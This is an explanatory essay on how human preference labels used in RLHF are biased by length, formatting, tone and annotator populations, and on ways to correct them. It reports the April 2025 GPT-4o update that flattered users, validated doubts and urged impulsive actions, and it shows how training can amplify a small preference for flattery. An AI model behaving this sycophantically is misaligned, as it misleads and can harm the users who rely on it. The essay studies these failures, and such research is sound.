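| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
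| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Each figure is the difference between an answer's win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival and its win rate when it has less. An effect of 19 points means that the more heavily formatted of two otherwise evenly matched answers wins about 60% of the time.

These features account for much of what a reward model can learn from the same data. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, predictions based on the features averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained in the usual way.

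Some traits make an answer more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and an informal tone helps on Arena but hurts in PRISM. A developer who pools these datasets therefore combines labels that reflect different preferences.

Annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, strongly disfavored answers that brought up environmental sustainability. Three quarters of them identified as politically center or left, and Movva and colleagues think they disfavored these answers because the topic had little to do with the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even when a user has asked about it.

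Movva and colleagues stress that these are correlations. On Arena, the two answers usually come from different AI models, so heavily formatted answers might win partly because stronger models use more formatting. The analysis also leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so it provides little evidence about accuracy.

### Length, confidence and accuracy

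The effect of length varies a great deal. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only about three words longer than rejected ones on average. But *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they value in AI answers with the ratings they give, found a much larger role for length. Although its survey hadn't asked about length, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, even after allowing for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

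In that study, the identity of the model and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length, raised this to 23.1%, and adding seven more measures of the text raised it to 25.6%, which left most of the variation unexplained. These figures are for ratings and may not apply to pairwise choices.

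An answer's confident tone can interfere with judgments of its accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more or less assertive answers, and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers varied the tone deliberately. It also means that asking annotators directly about accuracy doesn't fully remove the influence of tone.

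*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry scores for answers to clinical cases with separate grades for accuracy and harmlessness. Winning answers were longer than losing ones, and the preference scores tended to be higher where the safety-related grades were lower, for both short and long case descriptions. Scores with this pattern can't be used to measure safety, whoever compared the answers.

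### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Annotators may be rewarding deserved agreement more than flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three datasets of human picks, including Arena's and 32,891 pairs from Community Alignment, to test the common explanation that chatbots flatter because annotators prefer answers that agree with them. If that explanation is right, the preference should be clearest when the user is wrong and the other answer offers a correction. Winning answers were more validating on average, but the effect was small, differed between datasets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

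However, training can turn a small preference in the labels into a large one in the model. Suppose annotators pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.2, and the starting model flatters users 10% of the time. With a penalty constant $\beta$ of 0.05, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55. The trained model would flatter users 86% of the time.

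In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that users found too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

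Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and got favorable results on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the user results. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The model flattered users, which OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages.

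In this case, users approved of behavior that OpenAI did not intend, and OpenAI at first followed their approval. If the better answer were simply the one people pick, the update would have been an improvement, because people favored it in comparisons. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also called its explanation an early assessment and blamed ratings of single answers in particular.

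The conflict was not simply between users and experts, since OpenAI also considered user feedback during the weekend after the release, before it withdrew the update. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like a flattering reply at first but resent such replies after a month of receiving them.

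### When a label can be credited to a property

Longer answers can win more often even if annotators don't pick them for their length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what a developer must assume to conclude that length caused the choice. They model a prompt and two answers as a treatment that an annotator receives, as a patient receives a drug. Each annotator would give some label to every possible pair, but researchers see only the labels for the pairs that the annotator actually judges.

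Write $L(x;y,y')$ for the label an annotator would give if shown prompt $x$ and answers $y$ and $y'$, with 1 meaning that they pick $y$. Under three assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y'].$$

The left side is the share of all annotators who would pick $y$ if everyone judged the pair, and the right side is the share who picked $y$ among those who judged it.

The first assumption, consistency, is that the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to that pair. The second, no confounding, is that annotators who judge a pair don't differ in relevant ways from those who do not judge it. This assumption fails easily when people write their own prompts. Doctors, for example, ask more technical questions than other users and may also like more technical answers, so their choices don't show which of the same answers other users would prefer. The third,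 positivity, is that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset can include every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with two assumptions about features. They assume that a limited set of features, such as tone, correctness and length, captures everything in the texts that affects the reward, and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

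Suppose only completeness and length matter, and they add $a$ and $b$ to the log odds of winning. If annotators pick long, complete answers over short, incomplete ones 75% of the time, then $a+b=1.10$. More labels of this kind would make the total more precise but would not show how much of it comes from each feature. For that, the developer also needs pairs that compare a short, complete answer with a long, incomplete one. If annotators pick the short one 60% of the time, then $a-b=0.41$, which gives $a=0.75$ and $b=0.35$, so completeness has about twice the effect of length.

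Randomly assigning pairs to annotators could have shown that one text causes more picks than another, but not which feature was responsible, because texts differ in many ways at once. Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can measure a preference only for features that differ between the two answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 AI models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that was asked for diverse values, and they differ more in content.

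Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied how correlated features affect a reward model. They generated labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following a weight of three quarters. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested the models on new answers where the qualities tended to conflict.

| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar answers | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
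|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar answers would see almost no problem. In UltraFeedback, the source of the answers, the correlation is 0.63.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also simulated confounding with HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They used artificial labels to train models to predict how people with either goal, helpfulness or harmlessness, would judge answers to either kind of prompt. When each goal appeared with only one type of prompt, as in the original dataset, every model was right less than 55% of the time on the combinations missing from its training data. A training method designed to ignore prompt type helped only when the data included some of those combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that developers deliberately vary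 particular features of the answers when they collect labels.

### Reward or regret?

Even when researchers know exactly what people value, they can interpret a choice in two ways. Human comparisons in reinforcement learning began with short clips of behavior, such as a simulated robot moving. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge each clip by its regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best available.

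Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that someone could still earn from position $s$ by acting as well as possible. If chance plays no part, a clip that starts at $s_0$, ends at $s_n$ and collects rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ has

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t, \qquad \text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move costs \$1 and arriving pays \$50, so the most it can earn is \$45. In one clip the van makes two moves toward the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away, collecting a \$1 coin each time.

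| | Toward the destination | Away, collecting coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | 0 |
| Most it can still earn afterwards | 47 | 43 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 | 45 − (0 + 43) = 2 |
| Predicted share of picks, from partial return | 12% | 88% |
| Predicted share of picks, from regret | 88% | 12% |

Both predictions use the same logistic curve and the same payoffs. They differ only in what they assume people are comparing.

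When luck is involved, regret depends on the average result of each action. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win can have a high partial return and still count as a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk the payoffs of a similar delivery game, then asked them to compare clips. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual choices well. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for partial return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favor the clip that left the van better placed.

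The distinction also affects whether labels can show which option is better. Imagine a choice between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always picks the clip with the better outcome will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, for either prize, so her labels can't show whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9.

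In language model training, a reward score could represent the immediate value of a reply or how good a move it is in the conversation. A clarifying question, for example, may have little immediate value but lead to a much better answer later. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the same labels and even the same code fit both readings. Both readings imply the same behavior as long as the developer only wants the highest-scoring reply at each turn.

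The two readings lead to different results if the developer adds up scores over a whole conversation. Adding 1 to every score leaves the predicted picks unchanged, but it would reward a model for prolonging the conversation. Under the regret reading, the best reply at each turn should score 0, so a model would gain nothing from extra turns. The developer can't tell from the labels alone which reading is right.

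### Teaching people to fit the model

If people don't choose as the algorithm assumes, a developer can change the algorithm or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants the same payoffs, so that any change in participants' choices would come from how they used those payoffs.

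In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return and 43 others saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the number. Both groups' choices followed the preference model based on their number more closely than did the choices of 42 people who saw neither. In practice, developers can't show these numbers because they don't know the rewards in advance. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore trained groups of ten to calculate one quantity or the other, and this also moved their choices toward the matching model. When people then moved to a new game, only the training in partial return had a detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired the other group.

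The third experiment had nine people per group and changed only the question they were asked. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" moved choices toward partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" moved them toward regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people consider outcomes and future prospects instead moved choices significantly toward regret.

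The wording results are fragile because each group was small and the tests compared individual labels, although each person supplied dozens. The effects of showing the numbers and of training are more convincing. Training people in partial return made their labels fit that model better, but the reward functions learned from those labels still performed comparatively poorly.

Someone who believes the labels reflect a hidden quantity can regard the training as calibration. The payoffs stayed the same, and people learned to report a different function of them, much as a surveyor might ask for a field's perimeter instead of its area. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their aim this way, and the description suits their experiment well because the participants had learned the payoffs beforehand, whereas annotators comparing poems have no list of payoffs to consult.

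For an operationalist, each question defines its own target, so no group was wrong about which path was better.

The results also fit the view that questions produce preferences, because asking about decisions draws attention to different considerations than asking about outcomes. But the experiments can't show that people had no preference beforehand. They show that a fixed set of values doesn't determine a choice until something settles how people should apply those values. Good agreement with a preference model can therefore result partly from how the developer trained the annotators.

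### Correcting a biased label

Scientists correct biased instruments all the time, so a defender of preference labels can reply that length and style effects call for a correction, not for abandoning the measure. The usual method adds the unwanted feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = q_A-q_B+\gamma\,(\ell_A-\ell_B).$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's length, $\gamma$ is the effect of length on picks, and $q$ is what remains after accounting for length. The developer estimates $\gamma$ and $q$ from the labels, then uses only $q$. Formatting and other style features can have their own terms.

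In the earlier example, the long, complete answer won 75% of the time. Removing the true effect of length leaves a gap of 0.75, so the complete answer would win 68% of the time against an incomplete one of equal length. But if the dataset contained only long, complete answers and short, incomplete ones, the developer could attribute the whole advantage to length and conclude that the answers were equally good. The correction would then remove the effect of completeness, which the developer wanted to measure.

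The formula also assumes that length has the same effect everywhere. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best length differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, so a single $\gamma$ would correct too much on some prompts and too little on others. Preferences about format also vary between people. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A developer who removes the effect of formatting treats these preferences as distortions, but they might be tastes that a chatbot should satisfy.

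Hagendorff and Fabi suggest building the correction into the question by asking how good a summary is, given its word count. This avoids estimating $\gamma$, but it relies on annotators being able to discount length when asked.

Movva and colleagues tried a more direct correction. On Arena, people often voted against answers that refused harmful requests, so the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the labels where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. One trained after the reversals scored 46.2%, with no loss in other areas. Applying the same idea to Arena's leaderboard moved 16 of 30 AI models by at least 50 points, enough to turn an even match into a 57% win rate.

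The voters did prefer the answers that complied. The researchers overruled that preference because they already believed that a chatbot should refuse such requests. Every correction needs a standard like this from outside the labels. A developer can check corrected scores for medical answers against doctors' findings. To correct scores for poems, the developer would first have to decide whether a reader who likes a poem for its length is making a mistake.
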